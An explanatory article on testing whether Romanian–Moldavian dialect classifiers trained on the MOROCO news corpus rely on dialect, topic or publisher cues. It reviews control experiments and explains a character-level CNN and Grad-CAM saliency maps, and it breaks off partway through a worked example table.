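# Using Grad-CAM on character-level networks to test whether a text classifier relies on dialect or topic

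## What is being tested, and why accuracy cannot settle it

Dialect identification is the task of determining which variety of a language a piece of writing or speech belongs to. Researchers usually use a text classifier, a program that learns from examples. They train it on thousands of labeled texts, and the training procedure adjusts its internal weights until its outputs fit the labels. Its accuracy is the percentage of texts kept out of training that it labels correctly. High accuracy shows that something in the texts predicts the label, but not what that something is. A classifier that separates the news of two countries may have learned how people there spell and choose words, or only which events their newspapers cover.

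In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Machine Learning in Moldavian versus Romanian Dialect Identification*, Găman and Ionescu (2020) trained several classifiers to separate Romanian-language news published in Romania from news published in the Republic of Moldova. One was a character-level convolutional neural network (character-level CNN), which reads text as a sequence of characters and has no word list. It labelled 93.0% of full articles correctly, and 78.0% of first sentences when they trained and tested it on first sentences alone. Ten native speakers who labelled 120 first sentences averaged 53.2%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

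A simple model shows how wide that gap is. Suppose a reader, human or machine, is always right when a sentence contains a cue it can use and otherwise has a 50% chance of being right. If a share *c* of the sentences contains such a cue, accuracy is *c* + (1 − *c*)/2. The network's 78.0% accuracy then requires usable cues in 56% of the sentences, while the speakers' 53.2% requires them in about 6%. The model is crude, but it implies that in roughly half of these sentences the network uses cues that speakers of the language miss.

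### What "Moldavian" means here

The result is surprising partly because the written languages are so close. Butnaru and Ionescu (2019), who introduced the corpus in *MOROCO*, point out that Romania and the Republic of Moldova share one literary standard. Linguists distinguish the Moldavian sub-dialect mainly by pronunciation and only marginally by grammar and vocabulary, so most of the differences don't appear in writing. Some linguists reject any dialect boundary between the two countries. Butnaru and Ionescu cite Pavel (2008) for the view that the state border does not follow any significant isogloss (a line on the map where a feature of the language changes).

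People in northeastern Romania also speak the Moldavian sub-dialect. *RoDia* (2023), a dataset of spoken Romanian, lists Moldavian among the regional dialects of Romania and reports that experts have proposed classifications with 2 to 20 dialects. Its account of the dialects, given in an appendix, draws on Wikipedia. In the corpus, "Moldavian" is therefore a label for text from a Moldovan website. An article on a Romanian site is labelled "Romanian" even if its author comes from northeastern Romania and speaks Moldavian.

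### How the corpus came by its labels

MOROCO, the Moldavian and Romanian Dialectal Corpus, contains 33,564 news articles, 15,403 labelled Moldavian and 18,161 Romanian. Butnaru and Ionescu collected them from the five most popular news websites in each country and labelled them automatically by web domain (.md or .ro). Each article also has one of six topic labels (culture, finance, politics, science, sports, tech). The average article has about 309 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). This is far longer than the samples in most dialect corpora, so a classifier has many chances to find useful cues.

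Butnaru and Ionescu (2018) also replaced the names of people, places and organisations with a placeholder, a step known as named-entity masking. They explain on the corpus's download page that a city's name can give away the country and a footballer's name the topic. Masking removes the most obvious clues, but the label still indicates where a website is registered. Any difference between the five Romanian sites and the five Moldovan ones predicts the label equally well, whether it lies in the variety their journalists write, the events in their country or the habits of their editors.

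The test set does not help distinguish a network that has learned dialects from one that has learned to recognise publishers. Butnaru and Ionescu divided the articles into 21,719 for training, 5,921 for validation and 5,924 for testing, with the same proportions of dialects and topics in each part. They do not mention keeping any publisher out of training. If the same ten sites supply both the training and the test articles, a network that had only learned to recognise those sites would score as well as one that had learned the two dialects. Later researchers cannot easily check for this overlap, because the released files label each article by dialect and topic but not by publisher.

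The topic categories only partly prevent a classifier from relying on topic. Their distribution is mostly similar in the two halves of the corpus, with finance and politics the largest in both, so a classifier gains little from knowing that an article is about politics. But Romanian and Moldovan political reporters write about different governments, parties and scandals, so a classifier could still use these differences to tell their articles apart.

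### Three kinds of cue

A *dialect cue* is a spelling, word, word form or phrase that one speech community prefers whatever the subject. For example, Romanian sites write the word for "when" as *când*, while Moldovan sites often write *cînd*, and the word appears in articles on any subject. After masking the names, Butnaru and Ionescu found both spellings among the character sequences weighted most heavily by another of their classifiers, which was built on six-character strings.

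A *topic shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label only because the classes in the corpus discuss different subjects. The phrase *fondurile europene*, "the European funds", points to Romania because Romania receives such funds as a member of the European Union, and Moldova is not a member. A Moldovan journalist writing about the funds could use the same two words.

A *source cue* is a feature of a publisher or author, such as house style, that predicts the label only because that publisher or author's texts all have the same label in the corpus. For example, before masking, the string-based classifier gave high weight to part of "news.ro", the name of a website.

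Topic, source and dialect cues differ in what makes them stop working. A topic cue fails when both countries' papers cover the same event, and a source cue fails on a site that wasn't in the training data. A dialect cue should still work in both cases. Some features are hard to classify. The spelling *cînd* is a dialect cue if the whole Moldovan press uses it, but it is closer to house style if two of the five Moldovan sites use it because their editors insist. Without publisher labels, there is no way to tell from the corpus which is the case.

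Concrete evidence from French supports the worry about house style. In *Dialect and Variant Identification as a Multi-Label Classification Task*, Bernier-Colborne, Goutte and Léger (2023) examined a corpus of news from Belgium, Canada, France and Switzerland that Găman, Ionescu and others had compiled in the same way, with labels from web domains and placeholders for names. They found 6,044 pairs of near-identical texts with different country labels, presumably in many cases because two sites ran the same agency report. By a wide margin, the most common differences within a pair involved punctuation or the placeholders. The researchers inspected a sample by hand and judged that only 6% to 11% of the pairs showed a difference that might be dialectal. These texts make up about 1% of the French corpus, so they cannot account for much accuracy by themselves. But they show that quotation marks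 and masking errors can vary with the site while the language stays the same, and a character-level network takes in quotation marks along with the letters.

Çöltekin (2020), in *Dialect Identification under Domain Shift*, raised the same concern about MOROCO, noting that differences in style between the two countries' newspapers could survive masking and serve as a cue. Çöltekin still favored dialect as the explanation, because classifiers trained on the news kept some of their accuracy on tweets.

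### The test with human readers

The argument relies heavily on the speakers' 53.2%, so the details of the test matter. Găman and Ionescu drew 120 first sentences from MOROCO, sixty with each dialect label and ten for each combination of label and topic, all with names masked. Ten unpaid volunteers assigned a dialect and a topic to every sentence. Nine were native speakers of Romanian and one of Moldavian.

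The ten volunteers' individual scores on dialect ranged from 48.3% to 58.3%. Guessing at random between two options 120 times would give a score between about 41% and 59% in 95% of cases, so none of them clearly did better than chance. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because on the same sentences they averaged 70.4% at picking the right topic out of six, where random guessing would give about 17%.

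The volunteers labelled 63.5% of the sentences Romanian. Găman and Ionescu attribute this to the make-up of the group, because a Romanian reader assumes that a sentence is Romanian until something in it looks foreign. Combined with the average accuracy, the figure implies that the volunteers answered "Romanian" for about 67% of the Romanian sentences and about 60% of the Moldavian ones. They could barely tell the two kinds of sentence apart, so a more even split of answers would hardly have raised their low accuracy.

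A more important reason the one-sided panel matters is that native speakers in *Discriminating Similar Languages* (Goutte, Léger, Malmasi and colleagues, 2016) were better at recognising that a text was not in their own variety than that it was. They judged a dozen of the hardest sentences from each of three groups of similar languages, sentences that all or most of 22 competing systems had got wrong. For example, one Portuguese sentence describes a midfielder who has played for three Brazilian clubs, but it uses *médio* for "midfielder" and *época* for "season", which are European Portuguese in these senses. All eight Brazilian annotators correctly called it European, while both Portuguese annotators called it Brazilian. The two words were ordinary to the Portuguese annotators, who probably relied on the clubs.

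Nine Romanians reading Romanian news are in the same position as those two Portuguese annotators. A word that only Romanian journalists favour will look like ordinary Romanian to them, and they have no particular reason to know that a Moldovan would have put it differently. A panel split more evenly between Romanians and Moldovans might have scored higher, but the finding of Goutte and colleagues is only suggestive because it rests on twelve sentences per group.

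The volunteers also had to choose one of two answers. In *Enhancing Portuguese Variety Identification with Cross-Domain Approaches* (2025), three linguists could label a text "Undetermined" when it had no features specific to either variety. For social media posts, that answer made up 42% of the labels on which they agreed, mainly because the posts were short. Many of the 120 Romanian sentences may also have lacked features specific to either dialect. The volunteers split five to five on one that mentions only that a theatre hall burned down.

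Where the volunteers agreed, subject matter often seems to have guided them. All ten correctly assigned a sentence about the falling exchange rate of *leul moldovenesc* (the Moldavian leu) to Moldova; the masking had missed the adjective *moldovenesc*. Nine correctly assigned the sentence about European funds to Romania. All ten also assigned a sentence about scientists building "smart" trousers with artificial muscles to Romania, but it came from a Moldovan site. Găman and Ionescu suspect that the volunteers associated science news with the richer country.

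The network's score and the human scores are only loosely comparable. The 78.0% comes from the full test set, and Găman and Ionescu report no score for the network on the 120 sentences that people read. They also mention no practice for the volunteers comparable to the network's training on more than twenty thousand labelled examples. They prefer to compare the human scores with the classifiers' results on tweets, where the CNN does much worse. These differences probably don't fully explain the gap of some 25 points between the network and the speakers on news sentences, but because of them the gap's exact size means little.

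### Two hypotheses, and a third question

Găman and Ionescu propose two competing hypotheses. H1 is that the articles contain no dialect cues, so other factors, such as country-specific subjects, explain the classifiers' accuracy. H2 is that the articles do contain dialect cues, but people find them harder to notice than one would expect.

The accuracy figures are consistent with both hypotheses, since a network could score 93.0% by learning spellings and synonyms or by learning the two countries' news agendas. The drop to 78.0% on single sentences does not settle the question either, because a shorter text contains fewer cues of every kind. Găman and Ionescu concede that author style, publisher and subject are harder to recover from one sentence but do not vanish. The human scores also fit both hypotheses, though they are evidence against a crude version of H1. If masked first sentences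 were full of obvious subject clues, the volunteers would have used them, as they did with the leu. The network relies mostly on something that readers miss, which could be a faint difference in subject or punctuation as easily as one in dialect.

H1 and H2 are claims about whether the corpus contains dialect cues, whereas the question about the classifier is which cues it uses. *Cînd* could appear in thousands of articles, making H2 true, while the network got most of its accuracy from topics such as European funds and street protests. Găman and Ionescu accept H2 and add that their models sometimes rely on topic, which leaves open how much the models use dialect and how much they use topic.

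A saliency map scores each part of an input and is meant to show directly how much that part mattered to the model's decision. For a character-level network, the scores are usually shown as shading over the characters. Grad-CAM, a method from image recognition, produces such maps for convolutional networks, which is why Găman and Ionescu examined the CNN although their string-based classifiers were slightly more accurate. Suppose a Moldovan article mentions the leu and also spells "when" as *cînd*. If the network classifies it correctly, accuracy doesn't show which clue it used. A map with dark shading on *cînd* and none on the currency would suggest that the network relied on dialect, and the opposite pattern would suggest a topic shortcut. Both interpretations depend on the shading being faithful, meaning that it shows what the network used and not merely what looks sensible to a reader.

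## Removing topic cues from the corpus and the test

A researcher can learn a good deal about how a classifier uses topic before computing any Grad-CAM maps, by removing topic cues from the texts or by testing on texts where those cues no longer predict the label. Researchers usually mask names first, then balance the topic categories, and then try shorter texts and another genre, though each step leaves some shortcuts in place.

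### Masking names

Butnaru and Ionescu ran their string-based classifier on the original articles and again with named entities masked. Its accuracy on dialect fell only from 95.61% to 94.13%, which means about 350 errors instead of 260 on the 5,924 test articles.

When names were left in the articles, the classifier gave heavy weight to pieces of the words for Moldova, Romania and Bucharest. An article of some 300 words also contains many other cues to the same label, and a classifier retrained without names can use them to make up for most of the loss. The small drop therefore shows that names were replaceable, not that the classifier had ignored them. It does not show whether the replacements were dialect cues or more topic shortcuts.

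Masking left plenty of topic cues in the articles. When Butnaru and Ionescu repeated the comparison on the task of sorting articles into the six topics, masking lowered accuracy even less, from 93.23% to 92.68% on Moldavian articles and from 76.07% to 74.98% on Romanian ones. A dialect classifier can therefore still exploit the topic of a masked article.

Masking also misses some names. One sentence in the test with human readers reported that "ronaldinho" had retired, and all ten volunteers labeled it as sports. A Brazilian footballer's name reveals little about the country of publication, but an unmasked minister's name would reveal a lot. Adjectives and common nouns cause a subtler problem, because masking doesn't target them. After masking, the string-based classifier still gave high weight to part of *românesc* ("Romanian") and to *județ* ("county"), a territorial unit that Romania uses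 and Moldova currently doesn't.

The placeholders also carry information. Another sentence in the human test contains twelve of them, several in brackets, where an abbreviation presumably followed an organisation's full name. A character-level network can count placeholders and learn such patterns, which may vary with a site's house style. Jauhiainen, Jauhiainen and Lindén (2021), in *Naive Bayes-based Experiments in Romanian Dialect Identification*, avoided this by deleting the placeholders before training. Deleting them is easy, but it leaves grammatical gaps in the sentences.

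### Balancing the topic categories

If each country contributes the same number of articles per category, a classifier cannot score well merely by recognising sports or politics. MOROCO is already nearly balanced in this way, so exact balancing would probably change little.

Balancing cannot make the articles within a category alike. Suppose three in ten Romanian politics articles mention a scandal in Bucharest and no Moldovan article does. A classifier that answers "Romanian" whenever it finds the scandal and "Moldavian" otherwise will be right on 30% of the Romanian articles and all of the Moldovan ones. In a balanced category, that is 65% accuracy overall from one event. A few more such events would raise it much further.

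The cross-dialect experiments of Butnaru and Ionescu suggest that articles in the same category, such as politics, differ in content between the two countries. Their string-based topic classifier sorted 92.68% of the Moldavian test articles correctly when trained on Moldavian articles, but 82.31% when trained on Romanian ones. On Romanian test articles, it scored 74.98% with Romanian training and 68.21% with Moldavian training. Some of the gap could come from dialect vocabulary, or from sites filing the same story under different headings.

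A stricter design would match articles by event, so that every Romanian report on an earthquake or a football final, for example, has a Moldovan counterpart. This would remove far more topic cues than matching by category does, but the corpus would be smaller and contain little domestic news.

### Shorter texts and a new genre

Găman and Ionescu changed the test instead. They trained and tested their models on only the first sentences of news articles, then ran a cross-genre test by applying the same models to tweets.

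For this purpose they collected MOROCO-Tweets, a set of 215 tweets for validation and 5,022 for testing, divided almost evenly between the two countries. The tweets come from different sources and a different period than the news, and names in them are masked. The set has no topic labels with which to check whether the Romanian and Moldovan tweets discuss similar things.

The table gives the accuracy of the character-level CNN and two other models. The support vector machine (SVM) uses the same six-character strings as the classifier above. Romanian BERT is a language model that had learned from more than 15 gigabytes of Romanian text before Găman and Ionescu trained it on this task.

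| Model | Full articles | First sentences | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character-level CNN | 93.0% | 78.0% | 60.6% |
| String-based SVM | 93.9% | 82.9% | 68.0% |
| Romanian BERT | 93.2% | 86.4% | 66.1% |

The three models perform about equally well on articles but differ clearly on tweets. Random guessing gives 50%, so the CNN's lead over chance shrinks from 28 points on sentences to about 11 on tweets, or 38% of its original lead. The SVM keeps 55% of its lead and BERT keeps 44%. Găman and Ionescu go on to read the saliency maps of the CNN, which kept the smallest share of its lead among these three models.

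The move to tweets changes several things at once, so the lost points can't be read as the share of accuracy that came from shortcuts. The period and the publishers change, which disables shortcuts based on particular events and house styles. The texts are also shorter. By Çöltekin's count, a news sentence in MOROCO averages 159 characters and a tweet 92. Some Twitter users also leave off diacritics, typing *cind* or *cand* instead of *cînd* or *când*. The dialect difference remains in the plain letters, but a network that has learned to respond to *î* and *â* may miss it.

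Text length alone can account for large differences in score. Çöltekin trained classifiers on single sentences from a news corpus and obtained a macro F1 of 0.860 on other sentences and 0.950 on whole articles from the same corpus. (Macro F1 averages, over the two labels, a score that penalises both missed texts and false alarms. It is usually close to accuracy when the labels are evenly divided.) Because the training and the corpus were the same for both scores, length probably explains most of the nine-point difference, and most of the fall from articles to sentences in the table.

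The CNN's above-chance score on tweets is also ambiguous, because it could come from dialect or topic. With 5,022 tweets, the margin of error on its 60.6% is about 1.4 points, so the network did learn something useful from the news. Găman and Ionescu count this transfer as evidence for dialect cues, since the tweets come from another time and other sources. Their argument holds for short-lived topics, such as a scandal from the year before, but is weaker for subjects that belong to a country permanently. Romanians write about European funds and county councils in any year and on any platform, and Moldovans write about their own currency and institutions. A network that had learned only such subjects would also score above chance on tweets.

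The CNN also does not clearly beat people here. Its 60.6% is only 2.3 points above the best volunteer's score on news sentences, well within the margin of error of a 120-sentence test. The string-based models have a more convincing lead.

### Later results on Romanian tweets

VarDial, a series of workshops on similar languages and dialects, held competitions in 2020 and 2021 using Romanian tweets. The organisers gave all teams the news corpus and some labelled tweets, then scored them on tweets with hidden labels.

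Çöltekin won in 2020 with an F1 of 0.788, using SVMs on short strings of characters and words. When Çöltekin trained classifiers of this type on news alone, they reached 0.766 on the tweets, compared with 0.678 for Găman and Ionescu's SVM. The features differ somewhat, but a likely reason for the gap is that Çöltekin used every sentence of the articles, about 424,000 in all, while Găman and Ionescu used only the first sentence of each. Part of the drop in Găman and Ionescu's table may therefore reflect a shortage of training text rather than reliance on shortcuts.

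Çöltekin gained nearly two more points by adapting the classifiers to the tweets. The method labels the test tweets, adds those with confident labels to the training data, and trains again, which raised the news-trained system's score to 0.784. The winning entry was trained on the 215 validation tweets instead of news. Even without adaptation, training on these tweets gave a score of 0.782, slightly higher than the 424,000 news sentences had given.

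Çöltekin also found that tweets are easier to classify than news when the training and test texts are of the same genre. The F1 was 0.893 with about 5,200 tweets, used for training and testing in rotation, and 0.740 with 5,000 news sentences. Çöltekin's explanation is that informal writing contains more dialect, because Twitter users don't follow press conventions. Another possibility is that the same accounts supplied tweets to both the training and test portions, but Găman and Ionescu's description of MOROCO-Tweets does not identify the accounts.

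Results from the 2021 competition support this second explanation, at least in part. Jauhiainen and colleagues, who won it, first trained on one half of MOROCO-Tweets and tested on the other. Their classifier scored 0.807 using only lower-cased letters. They noticed that the Romanian and Moldavian tweets differed in their use of characters other than letters, so they restored punctuation and capitals, and the score rose to 0.838. Adding lists of strings that occurred in only one dialect raised it to 0.841.

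Then the organisers released 5,282 newly collected tweets, and the same design scored 0.727, despite training on twice as many tweets as before. The earlier score was slightly inflated because Jauhiainen and colleagues had tuned their settings on the half they tested on. But an eleven-point drop between two sets of tweets is hard to explain by dialect or genre. Some of what the classifier had learned must have been specific to the first collection, perhaps its accounts or the events of those weeks. An adaptive version did better on the new tweets and won with 0.777.

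Three of the studies let us compare training on news with training on tweets. The test tweets differ from row to row, so the figures are comparable only within a row. The last row comes from Ceolin (2021), *Comparing the Performance of CNNs and Shallow Models for Language Identification*, which used a character-level CNN modelled on the one Butnaru and Ionescu built for MOROCO, and either trained it on tweets from scratch or trained it on news first.

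| F1 on tweets | News only | News and tweets | Tweets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Çöltekin, SVMs without adaptation | 0.766 | – | 0.782 |
| Jauhiainen and colleagues, letters only | 0.668 | 0.720 | 0.789 |
| Ceolin, character-level CNN | – | 0.709 | 0.700 |

Jauhiainen and colleagues found that adding the whole news corpus to about 2,600 tweets made their classifier worse. Their method counts strings, so the far larger news corpus may have outweighed the tweets. Ceolin's result is more relevant to the Grad-CAM maps because it concerns nearly the same network. Training first on more than 30,000 labelled articles improved the score by less than one point. If the network had learned from the news many spellings and word preferences that Moldovans also use on Twitter, the gain should have been larger, though later training on tweets can overwrite what a network learned earlier.

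Ceolin raised the scores to 0.756 and 0.749 by adding ten copies of each tweet with the words shuffled. Shuffling breaks up phrases but leaves words whole, so the useful cues were probably mostly inside words. These cues could equally be spellings or topic words. On the new tweets of 2021, the network scored only 0.653, and Ceolin concluded that it had overfitted, meaning it had learned details of its training tweets that did not hold elsewhere.

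Ceolin and Zhang (2020) reported the same weakness earlier in *Discriminating between standard Romanian and Moldavian tweets using filtered character ngrams*. Of the models they trained on news, SVMs and CNNs were the most accurate on news articles but lost much of their accuracy on tweets. Their best model on tweets was a Naive Bayes classifier, a simpler model that adds up the evidence from each string separately, with the most common strings removed from its input. It scored 0.715 on the validation tweets and 0.667 on the test tweets, enough for third place in 2020. Evidently, the model that scores highest on news has not always learned the most transferable cues, so a researcher who chooses a network for its news accuracy may end up applying Grad-CAM to the wrong network.

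### Changing topic and publisher together

The corpus of Belgian, Canadian, French and Swiss news described earlier is designed to keep topics and publishers separate between its training, validation and test sets. Găman, Domingues and colleagues collected its 413,522 short passages by searching news sites for keywords (*FreCDo*, 2022). They searched for "war" and "Ukraine" for the training set, "Russia" and "United States" for the validation set, and "global warming" and "Covid" for the test set. For each country, they used a different site for each set.

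Their best model was CamemBERT, a BERT-style model for French. It labelled 73.5% of the validation passages correctly, with a macro F1 of 0.478, and 55.8% of the test passages, with a macro F1 of 0.397. Always giving the most common label would have scored 41.5% on the test, with a macro F1 of 0.147. The F1 values are low partly because the model did worst on passages from Canada, which made up only 944 of the 36,733 test passages.

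The model may have done better on validation than on test because the subject was familiar. Both parts use new sites, but judging by the collection period of November 2021 to March 2022, the validation articles about Russia date largely from the months around the invasion of Ukraine, so they overlap in subject with the training articles. Găman and colleagues describe the overlap between the parts as marginal, which seems to understate it for training and validation. However, the proportions of the four countries also differ between validation and test, and the researchers used the validation passages to decide when to stop training.

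They report no score for an ordinary random division of the same passages, so it is unknown how much the stricter design lowers the score. The training data also has only one Belgian site and one Swiss site, so each site's habits predict its country perfectly, and nothing in training favors dialect over house style. A poor test score then shows that the model learned the wrong cues, but the texts may still have contained dialect cues it could have learned. Training on several sites per country, as in MOROCO, would make the model more likely to learn them.

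This design still leaves the classifier one kind of shortcut. CamemBERT gave high scores to *septante* and *nonante*, the Belgian and Swiss words for 70 and 90, which are genuine dialect cues. But it also gave a high score to *francs*, which points to Switzerland because of the currency. Prices appear in articles about both war and Covid, so changing the keywords doesn't remove them.

### Masking content words, and using the same text twice

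*Enhancing Portuguese Variety Identification with Cross-Domain Approaches* extends masking from names to other words. The researchers replaced names with general labels such as LOCATION, and ordinary words with their part of speech, such as NOUN, a method they call delexicalisation. They varied the probability of replacing each kind of word from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. They masked only the training texts, because a classifier in use will be given unmasked text.

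To choose the settings, they trained on one domain at a time (journalism, law, politics, literature, web pages or social media) and validated on the others. Moderate masking helped slightly, and heavy masking of ordinary words hurt performance. For a model based on word or character strings, the best setting masked 20% of the ordinary words and 60% of the names. For a Portuguese BERT model, the best setting masked 60% of the ordinary words and none of the names.

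Much of the difference between dialects is in word choice, so heavy masking removes dialect cues along with topic cues. A program that replaces every noun with NOUN deletes the Moldavian *tenismen* ("tennis player") as well as the vocabulary of party politics. Full masking is still useful as a diagnostic. If a Romanian network kept most of its accuracy with all nouns, verbs and adjectives masked, it could hardly be relying mainly on topic. It would more plausibly be relying on spellings like *cînd*, along with punctuation.

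For the final test, the researchers trained their models on all six domains together and evaluated them on FRMT, a translation benchmark that contains the same texts in European and Brazilian Portuguese. Masking during training raised the F1 by about 13 points for the string-based model and 10 points for BERT, which reached 77.25%. Without masking, the string-based model scored 46.95%, no better than guessing. It tended to rely on names, so it gave both versions of a text the same label and got one wrong.

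Masking had brought only marginal gains in cross-domain validation, probably because a Brazilian place name predicts Brazilian Portuguese in a court ruling as well as in a tweet, so a model can use this shortcut in both domains. The Romanian test on tweets has the same weakness. Every topic shortcut is useless on a pair of texts with the same content, one in each dialect, because it pushes both texts towards the same label. Nobody has published such a test for the Romanian CNN. One could commission it by asking journalists in Chișinău and Bucharest to write up the same agency reports, preferably with several journalists in each city so that one writer's habits aren't mistaken for national usage.

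### Holding out a topic or a news site

Two further controls keep the genre the same. In one, a held-out-topic test, the researcher trains on five of MOROCO's categories and tests on the sixth, repeating this for each category. A network that relies on mentions of governments and parties should do badly on sports if it saw no sports news in training. The released files already contain the topic labels. A fair comparison requires a second network trained on the same number of articles drawn from all six categories, since otherwise a drop in performance could come from having less training data. Science would be the smallest test set, with 877 Moldavian articles in the entire corpus.

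Research on identifying authors shows that such a division can fail to separate topics. *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2026) surveys tests in which the training and test texts differ in subject or genre. In one controlled experiment, the score of a classifier based on three-character strings fell from 100% to 44.6% when the experimenters swapped the domains. But on one benchmark labelled "cross-topic", a model that used only content words still scored 0.95 at separating authors, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, because topics had leaked across the division. The same check would suit MOROCO. A classifier trained on the nouns alone and tested on the held-out category would show how much of the network's accuracy those nouns can reproduce. Some of the nouns will be dialect cues, so the result is an upper limit on what topic nouns can contribute.

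Function words such as "and" or "when" are a safer basis than nouns, but Wang cites a Greek newspaper corpus with two authors in which four of the ten frequent function words varied significantly with topic. Wang argues that no feature is inherently independent of topic. Whether a feature is independent in practice depends on how a model encodes and scores it, and on the texts chosen for the test.

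A held-out-site test controls for source cues by leaving one Romanian and one Moldovan site out of training and testing the network on those two. With five sites per country, there are 25 possible pairs. This test would show how much the 93.0% score depends on familiar publishers, while leaving genre and length almost unchanged. A second test would divide the ten sites into two arbitrary groups, each with sites from both countries, and train the same network to tell the groups apart. If it scored about as well on this task as on Romania against Moldova, its accuracy in telling the countries apart would not be evidence that it relies on dialect.

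Both tests need publisher labels, so someone would have to trace the articles to their publishers or collect new ones. The score for each held-out site would be more informative than the average. If only two of the five Moldovan sites write *cînd*, a network that depends on this spelling should do well when either of those two is held out, because it can learn the spelling from the other, and poorly when any of the remaining three is held out.

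## Building the character-level network and computing the map

Grad-CAM uses numbers that a network computes while classifying a text, so the map depends on how the network is built. Butnaru and Ionescu designed the Romanian network, and Găman and Ionescu reused it with slightly different training settings.

This section explains the network by following one sentence through it, the invented opening of a Moldovan article: *alegeri vor fi cînd decide parlamentul, nu pînă atunci.* ("There will be elections when parliament decides, not before then.") The word *alegeri* ("elections") is a possible topic shortcut. The dialect cues are *cînd* ("when") and *pînă* ("until"), both spelled with the Moldovan *î*.

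### From characters to a label

The network first replaces each character with its number in a list of 105 characters. The list contains upper- and lower-case letters, including Romanian letters such as *ă*, *â* and *î*, the digits and 33 other symbols. Any other character becomes a blank. These blanks could help the network identify which website a text came from. Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to characters, has two versions of the Romanian letters *ș* and *ț*, one with a comma below and one with a cedilla. If the list has only one version, the network receives a blank wherever a website uses the other.

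The first-sentence version of the network takes exactly 1,000 characters, and the full-article version takes 5,000. Longer texts are cut off at the limit, and zeros, called padding, fill the remaining positions after shorter ones. The example sentence has 55 characters, so 945 of its 1,000 positions are padding.

Next, an embedding layer replaces each character's number with a list of 128 numbers, which the network learns during training. The sentence is now a table with 1,000 rows and 128 columns. The network starts with no information that *î* and *â* stand for the same sound, so it can learn to treat them alike or differently.

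A convolutional filter is a set of weights that slides along this table. In the first layer, each filter is seven characters wide and covers 7 × 128 = 896 numbers at a time. At each position, it multiplies these numbers by its weights and adds the results. A filter that had learned to respond to *î* between two consonants would produce a high output at *cînd*. An activation function called a thresholded ReLU then sets every output below one millionth to zero, so in practice only positive outputs remain. The layer has 128 filters, and the outputs of one filter at all positions form its feature map.

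Max-pooling keeps only the highest of every three neighbouring outputs in each feature map. This shortens the map to about 333 positions and discards where in each group the highest output was. The second convolution has 128 filters of width 7, which combine the pooled outputs of all the first-layer filters, and the third has 128 filters of width 3. The same pooling follows each of these convolutions, reducing the length to about 111 and then 37 positions. The example sentence takes up only about two of the final 37.

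Two fully connected layers of 128 units each then combine the outputs. Every unit has a separate weight for each input. If the network feeds in the outputs from all positions side by side, as is usual in this design, the first layer can weight the same filter's output differently at the beginning and end of a text. During training, dropout switches off a random 30% of these units at each step, which discourages the network from depending on any single one.

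The last layer produces one score for each class, *y*(M) for Moldavian and *y*(R) for Romanian. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes, it simplifies to

P(Moldavian) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*y*(M) − *y*(R)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 3 and 1 give about 88%, and so do scores of 12 and 10.

### The squeeze-and-excitation block

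A squeeze-and-excitation block follows each pooling step. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (Hu, Shen, Albanie and colleagues, 2017) introduced this block for image recognition. A filter near the input covers only a few characters, so its output carries no information about the rest of the text. The block adds some by strengthening or weakening each filter's output based on the outputs of all the filters across the whole text.

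The block first averages each feature map over all positions (the squeeze step), which gives 128 averages. The excitation step passes these through a small layer with a ReLU and then a second layer with a sigmoid, whose output lies between 0 and 1, to produce one weight per filter. Finally, the block multiplies each feature map by its weight. Hu and colleagues chose the sigmoid because it can give several filters a high weight at once, whereas softmax weights must sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others.

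The small layer in the Romanian network has only two units, so the block must compress its information about the whole text into two numbers. Butnaru and Ionescu also tried four and eight units, but these performed worse. In a text full of words like *cînd*, the block could learn to strengthen other filters that respond to Moldovan spellings.

The blocks raised accuracy on dialect from 92.75% to 92.99%, or about 14 more correct test articles. They helped more with sorting Romanian articles by topic, where the macro F1 rose from 65.0% to 68.8%. But they complicate the saliency map, because they make a filter's output at *cînd* depend partly on the other words in the text and, since the averages include padding, on the text's length.

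### Where the design comes from

Butnaru and Ionescu based their network on the one in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015), which was the first work to apply convolutional networks to characters alone. That network reads up to 1,014 characters from an alphabet of 70 and has six convolutional layers, with widths 7, 7, 3, 3, 3 and 3. It represents each character by a fixed code instead of a learned list of numbers. The Romanian version keeps the first three convolutional layers and adds the embedding layer and the squeeze-and-excitation blocks.

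Zhang and colleagues found that simpler models based on counting word sequences remained strong on datasets of up to several hundred thousand texts, and that character-level networks began to do better only with several million. MOROCO is far smaller than that, so the slight lead of the string-based classifiers is not surprising.

In *A Character-level Convolutional Neural Network for Distinguishing Similar Languages and Dialects*, Belinkov and Glass (2016) had already combined learned character embeddings with convolution for dialect identification. Their network applies filters of widths 1 to 7 in parallel and keeps only each filter's highest output across the text. This discards the order of the cues, whereas the Romanian network partly preserves it.

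Belinkov and Glass's Arabic system placed sixth of 18 in a 2016 competition, and one of its errors looks like a topic shortcut. It labelled a Standard Arabic passage about the war in Lebanon as Levantine, the dialect group of that region. They suspect that the word for "Lebanese" caused the error.

### Deriving the map

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) developed the method for images and used it to find a shortcut in a network trained to tell doctors from nurses in photographs. The network scored 82% on a more balanced test set, and the maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, the score rose to 90%.

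The computation starts from a convolutional layer, normally the last. Selvaraju and colleagues expect this layer to offer the best compromise because its filters respond to more complex patterns than those in earlier layers, while its feature maps still preserve location, which the fully connected layers after it lose.

Let *A*ₖ(*t*) be the output of filter *k* at position *t*, and let *T* be the number of positions. For a chosen class score *y*, Grad-CAM first computes the gradient ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*t*), the rate at which the score would change if that output alone rose slightly. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, computes these gradients for all filters and positions in one partial backward pass through the network.

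The second step averages the gradients of each filter over all positions, which gives the filter's weight:

αₖ = (1/*T*) Σₜ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*t*)

The third step multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results at each position and sets negative totals to zero:

*L*(*t*) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ *A*ₖ(*t*))

A position therefore gets a high value if filters respond strongly there and those filters, on average over the text, raise the score.

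### A worked example

Suppose the last layer had only two filters and four positions, one each for *alegeri*, *cînd*, *pînă* and padding. The table gives invented outputs and the gradients of the Moldavian score.

| | *alegeri* | *cînd* | *pînă* | Padding | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
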